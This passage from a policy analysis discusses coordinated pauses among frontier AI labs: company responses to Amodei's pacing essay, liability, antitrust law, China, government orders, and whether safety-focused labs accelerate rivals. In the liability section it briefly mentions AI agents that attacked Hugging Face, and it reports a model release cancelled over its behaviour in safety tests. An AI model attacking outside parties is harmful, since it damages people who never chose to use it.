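- Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
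- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training, so support for the essay isn't a promise to pause. Most responses in the table came within nine hours or a few days.

| Company | Main business | Safety score | Response |
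|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | 2.28 | Altman agreed, and committed OpenAI to the same access for evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | part of Alphabet | 2.01 | Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work |
| xAI | part of SpaceX | 0.65 | Musk wrote "Dario is right" |
| Microsoft | software and cloud computing | not graded | Suleyman called for coordination, including disclosure to outsiders |
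| Meta | social media and advertising | 1.32 | Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination |
| Nvidia | chips | not graded | Huang saw no need for a slowdown |

Large technology firms are on both sides. Meta's low score fits its rejection, but xAI scored even lower and Musk supported the essay, although his three words did not commit xAI to anything. Trump's adviser David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show that they were seeking regulatory capture.

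Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, suggested that the company would let evaluators in but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a unilateral training delay. A company's position on coordination is evidently a poor guide to whether it will take a small step alone.

### Are markets and liability enough?

Zuckerberg bases his case against coordination on the argument he made when explaining the Muse delay, that customers and liability already push companies to be careful. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also told NBC News that each lab should take whatever time it needs when it sees a problem.

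Huang similarly said that a company should pause and fix a product it notices is unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Both executives therefore accept some pauses, but they object to pausing over a danger in someone else's system or one that nobody has yet found in their own.

Part of Zuckerberg's argument is persuasive. A company that waits for an agreement may do nothing in the meantime, and it doesn't need one to abandon a risky training run. His approach would also be quicker in an emergency that affected only one company's model.

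The weakness is that the victims may not be customers. Hugging Face hadn't bought the agents that attacked it, so it couldn't have protected itself by choosing a different supplier. Someone who dies in an epidemic started with the help of an AI model may never have used one.

Liability is meant to make companies pay for harm to outsiders, but it works slowly, and courts can order compensation for a disaster only after it has happened. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social networks could do to children and teenagers. The settlement is large enough to support Zuckerberg's point that liability is real, but it came years after the states sued and equals less than four weeks of revenue at Meta's third-quarter 2026 rate.

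### The weakest link

Coordination matters because the least careful company can undo the caution of the others. Suppose three companies can each cause a catastrophe independently. Two have a 1% chance of doing so in a given year and the third has a 10% chance, so the total risk is about 11.8%. Halving the risk at both careful companies lowers the total only to 10.9%, while halving it at the careless company lowers the total to 6.9%.

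This argument is the strongest support for the third claim, because one company that refuses to pause can leave most of the danger in place. Its refusal also gives the other companies a reason not to pause, as formal models of a technology race predict. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that each company can slow only itself, so all may move faster than any of them thinks wise.

The argument applies only to companies that can build a dangerous system. Mistral's refusal to pause would matter less than Meta's, now that Meta is close to the frontier. How much rivals matter also depends on the danger. If only one company's newest model can break into well-protected systems, a pause there removes most of the immediate risk even if every rival carries on. In that case, the obstacle is the leader's own unwillingness to stop, and its rivals aren't a good reason to continue.

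Companies would also have to verify that others had stopped. Evaluators inside each company could do this, but Suleyman said in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) that the industry still had to find a neutral organisation and define the evaluators' role. Amodei named METR as an example, but Olson writes that sceptics object to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Karpf says that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work because the government can impose serious penalties.

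### Would a joint pause be legal?

Companies that agreed to pause together could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that agree to delay their products deprive customers of something they could otherwise buy. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

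Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The labs then lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". There is a real danger that companies would use private talks about safety to divide the market or keep out newcomers. An exemption could reduce that danger by covering only specified safety measures and requiring a regulator to attend the talks.

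The Defense Production Act may offer another route, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Makers and distributors of medical supplies had such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. Mascellino reported that its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a voluntary accord can't exempt them from antitrust law.

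Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle during an emergency than when planning for one. If a company publishes evidence of a severe danger and its rivals each decide to stop, they haven't made an agreement. They can also ask the government to order a halt. But they can't safely promise one another beforehand that they will all stop. The law is the same for every company, although Google has particular reason to be careful because a court ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search.

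### The China objection

Even a legal agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. Amodei accepts this limit and warns in the essay that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". Sacks and other critics go further and argue that any slowdown helps an adversary with no such scruples.

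The objection is much stronger against a long slowdown than against an emergency pause. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is a fair measure of the lead, American companies could stop for six weeks and still be more than two months ahead. A lead over China would also not reduce the harm from an accident in an American laboratory.

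Agreement with China is difficult but perhaps not impossible. The White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. In an emergency, either side could use it to warn that a certain kind of model was dangerous, but it couldn't confirm that either side had stopped. As a precedent for verification, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile bases.

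Companies with very different safety scores raise the China objection, so it is a shared obstacle to a pause. Amodei uses it to limit how long a slowdown can last, whereas Zuckerberg uses it to oppose delays of even a month. Safety orientation may therefore affect how readily a company treats the objection as decisive.

### What a government order changes

A government order would remove the obstacles that depend on a company's own choices or its rivals' good faith, but it would do much less about those that come from physics, contracts or foreign countries.

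| Obstacle | Effect of an order on all American developers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | the chief executive no longer decides whether to stop | someone still has to detect the danger and tell the government |
| Money | American rivals can't take customers by continuing | chips and staff still cost money |
| Open weights | no new releases; cloud companies may have to stop running a model | private copies |
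| Embedded products | the company has to withdraw the model | disruption for customers |
| Antitrust | companies obey the government instead of making an agreement | talks beforehand are still risky |
| China | American companies stop together | Chinese developers can continue |

A regulator's order to pause would matter most at a company whose controlling shareholder didn't want to stop. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, but those votes wouldn't let him override a regulator. Anthropic's managers might need an order less, although it would stop rivals from carrying on and taking their customers.

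An order aimed at a single company does not protect it from competitors. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its competitors kept selling their models. If a company that reported early warnings could be the only one halted, companies would have reason to hide them.

The law would have to settle in advance who can order a pause and on what evidence. The outline Amodei published in November has five principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The evaluators would be particularly useful in an emergency, because a regulator in Washington is unlikely to notice a dangerous training run on its own.

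Stock exchanges suspend trading automatically when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to argue about whether to stop during a collapse. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this as a model for AI. Dangerous behaviour by an AI system is harder to measure than a share price, so an automatic rule would sometimes stop harmless work. Companies could tolerate those mistakes if each halt lasted only a few days and was followed by a quick review.

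## Do safety-focused labs slow their rivals or speed them up?

How difficult a pause would be depends partly on how hard companies are already racing. A safety-focused lab affects this even unintentionally, because its rivals watch the products it sells as well as its safety promises.

### The case for careful labs at the frontier

Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but develops it anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that Frazier quotes. It argues that powerful AI is coming regardless, so careful developers should be among those building the best models. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic instead aims to be careful and still succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete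 on safety, a strategy it calls a "race to the top".

In the November essay, Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. If many developers can build powerful AI, the danger depends on each one's safeguards, how carefully it trains its models and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong.

The bet makes sense only if three premises are true:

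1. Without the careful lab, its rivals would build equally powerful AI at nearly the same time.
2. A lab at the frontier can influence rivals and governments in ways that an outsider can't.
3. The lab's own work doesn't speed up the race much.

The second and third premises are in tension. Rivals pay attention to Anthropic's safety policies partly because Anthropic takes their customers, but losing customers also makes them hurry.

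### Would rivals get there at the same time?

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, another company would apparently soon reach its current level.

A leading lab speeds up its rivals, which study its papers, hire its staff, copy its products and sometimes train their models on its models' answers. Suppose a rival is four months behind and gets a third of its speed from these sources. Without them, it would need six months to reach the leader's present position, and its later progress would also be a third slower.

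The people who rely on this premise also helped make it true. Several of Anthropic's founders led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and those models showed the rest of the industry how much language models improve with size. Google had capable language models by 2021, so someone would probably have built such systems without Anthropic's founders, but perhaps later and with less publicity.

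Whether powerful AI is "coming anyway" also depends on governments. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible. They disagree about what governments could achieve, and measuring the gap between two companies' models wouldn't resolve that.

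### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is the spread of safety frameworks. When Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, it hoped other companies would introduce similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. GovAI counts 11 other companies with such frameworks and reports that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

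But Anthropic wasn't the only influence on them:

| Company | First framework | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | the British government was asking leading developers for their safety policies before its November summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | OpenAI had received the same request |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | the Seoul summit took place a few days later |
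| Meta, xAI (draft) | February 2025 | both had agreed in Seoul to publish by then |

The nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, also helped develop the idea and promoted it to other developers. It had no frontier model, so an outsider can evidently have some influence. But a policy that a competitor already follows is probably more persuasive than an outsider's proposal, because other companies can't easily dismiss it as impractical.

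The frameworks then influenced legislation. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Laws also apply to companies that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily, so legislation may be the most important way Anthropic's example spread.

Anthropic also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admits that this mostly didn't happen. Once its models began to pass quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. A frontier lab may therefore see a danger first but lack the evidence to convince others.

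### Did the weakening spread too?

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs. At least two had already weakened theirs. Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend partly on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals that April. Of the four leading companies, only Meta, whose weaker framework also dates from 2026, could have been following Anthropic's decision.

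However, the exceptions for careless rivals have a precedent in Anthropic's first policy, which allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added its exception in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. The exception may therefore have spread from Anthropic much as the frameworks did.

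The dates don't prove that anyone copied the loophole, since all three companies faced the same competition and political climate. The evidence of copying is stronger for the frameworks themselves, because GovAI found that companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. No comparable finding exists for the loophole.

Anthropic's newest policy includes a mechanism for a race to the top. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. The promise therefore works best for cheap improvements. OpenAI matched an improvement of this kind when it responded to Amodei's September essay. It quickly promised outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic had promised, which costs a company little until the evaluators recommend stopping something.

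### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. Within three weeks The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned staff to AI products, including some from its trust and safety department. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year. Google also planned to speed up its reviews of possible harms through a "green lane" and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

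Employees told Bloomberg that the hurry had affected safety decisions. They said Jen Gennai, the head of Google's AI governance team, overruled reviewers who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later denied having issued a code red himself. In October 2025 he said that Google had been working on a chatbot that still had too many problems when ChatGPT came out, but that Google would probably have released it a few months later anyway. Co-founder Sergey Brin has said that Google was too scared to offer people chatbots because they say dumb things. By Pichai's account, OpenAI sped up Google's first chatbot by months at most, though he has an obvious reason to suggest that Google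 was close behind.

Google's faster reviews may have mattered more than bringing one launch forward by three months, because they shorten the checks on every later product. The change also does not fit the common account of the industry, because a specialist lab made a large technology firm less cautious.

OpenAI, though, had the backing of a large firm, Microsoft, which put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

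Anthropic also had a part in ChatGPT's launch, according to a 2023 Atlantic article based on interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic and told staff in November 2022 to launch one within weeks. Anthropic did have a working version of Claude but was holding it back to avoid starting a race. If the article is right, a lab can speed up a rival with a product it has decided not to release.

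### Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots

Four years later, a large firm put pressure on a specialist lab. Meta released its Muse agent in September 2026, and it quickly reached the top of Apple's app charts. OpenAI announced a rival product, Dots, before the end of the month. Muse's success "compelled" it to do so, according to Forlini (2026) in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*.

A personal agent takes more than four weeks to build from scratch, so OpenAI must have already been working on one. Muse may have affected when OpenAI announced Dots, how finished it was by then or how many people worked on it, but OpenAI would probably have built it anyway. OpenAI has not published an earlier target date to compare with the actual launch date.

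OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in safety tests at about the time it unveiled Dots. Competition from Meta evidently didn't push OpenAI into selling Astra, although a rival agent was taking attention away from its products.

Meta is now competing with the frontier models too. In October it released Muse Wonder, which the testing company Vals ranked first on cybersecurity tasks. Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, about twice its 2025 total, and Forlini notes that it has to justify the spending to investors. Bill Nguyen, a technology entrepreneur, told her that Meta had caught up "way faster than I thought". A company that scores poorly on safety can therefore speed up the race whatever Anthropic does, which supports the first premise of Anthropic's argument.

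### How much speed does Anthropic add?

Rivals may also have copied Anthropic's own products. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June, though both may have planned theirs independently. Coding agents are an important case because companies also use them to develop AI.

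Anthropic has since moved from catching up to leading. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that it had two profitable quarters in a row and was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. An argument for working at the frontier doesn't automatically justify taking the lead. A lab slightly behind the leader could still do research on powerful models, advise governments and publish policies for others to copy, while putting less pressure on its rivals.

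A lead gives a company room for a short pause, but this helps only if the company pauses. Anthropic's November training delay is the main example so far. Race models suggest that an additional competitor makes every lab hurry more, so Anthropic slows other labs only if its influence outweighs the pressure it adds by competing.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The statement that the Center for AI Safety organised against Anthropic on 18 November 2026 rejects the idea that the company is a careful lab at all. Constantin relays three charges from the center's announcement:

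- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, yet presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its safety policy in February and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger. Few of them have inside knowledge of Anthropic, so their number and fame are better evidence of the company's reputation than of its conduct. According to Constantin, Dan Hendrycks, who heads the center, said that the signatories all see a danger in a company that comes to believe its dominance is good for everyone. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a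 competitor of Anthropic.

The charges have a factual basis. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus much as the center did, and nobody disputes that the pledge to pause is gone. It is less fair to say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", as the statement does, because the company announced the February change and explained it at length. The lobbying charge fits Anthropic's leaked draft bill but leaves out the company's support for SB 53 and for stricter federal rules.

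Anthropic replied to its safety critics ten days after the statement. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had sought to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and that "we remain true to our vision". The spokesperson restated the argument for careful labs at the frontier but did not answer any of the three charges.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Anthropic's former allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety in September. But even if Anthropic is racing, it doesn't follow that the race would be slower without it. Some signatories,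 such as Verdon, don't want the race to slow down.

### What evidence would help?

To measure how a lab affects its rivals' speed, researchers would have to know what those rivals would have done without it. Comparing release dates isn't enough, because companies use similar chips and methods and tend to develop similar capabilities at about the same time. If two labs launch agents in the same month, one may have hurried the other, or both may have independently finished work they began a year earlier.

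Rivals' internal plans from before and after a launch would be the most useful evidence:

| What to compare | Sign that a lab speeds up its rival | Sign that it makes its rival more careful |
|---|---|---|
| planned release dates | they move forward | they move back to allow more tests |
| staff and chips | they go to a competing product | they go to safeguards |
| safety reviews | reviewers get less time or lose their veto | reviewers adopt the lab's methods |
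| plans after the lab announces a delay | the rival relaxes its schedule too, because it had been hurrying to keep up | the rival uses the time for safety work |

The two signs in the last row can occur together. If a rival slowed down after the lab's delay, that would show both that the lab had been adding pressure before and that its restraint can spread.

Interruptions that a lab didn't choose are particularly informative. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model for 18 days. If OpenAI or Google postponed a launch then, competition from Anthropic had probably been hurrying them. But 18 days is short compared with most release plans, so it would prove little if they kept to theirs. Anthropic's training delay gives researchers a longer period to study. They could check whether rivals changed the start dates of their next training runs after the 30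 November announcement.

Companies keep such plans secret, and lawsuits are one of the few ways they become public. Altman's 2015 email to Musk about getting ahead of Google came out in Musk's case against OpenAI. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could be a quicker source. If each company gave them its planned dates in confidence, they could later report how far a rival's launch had moved those dates without revealing the plans.
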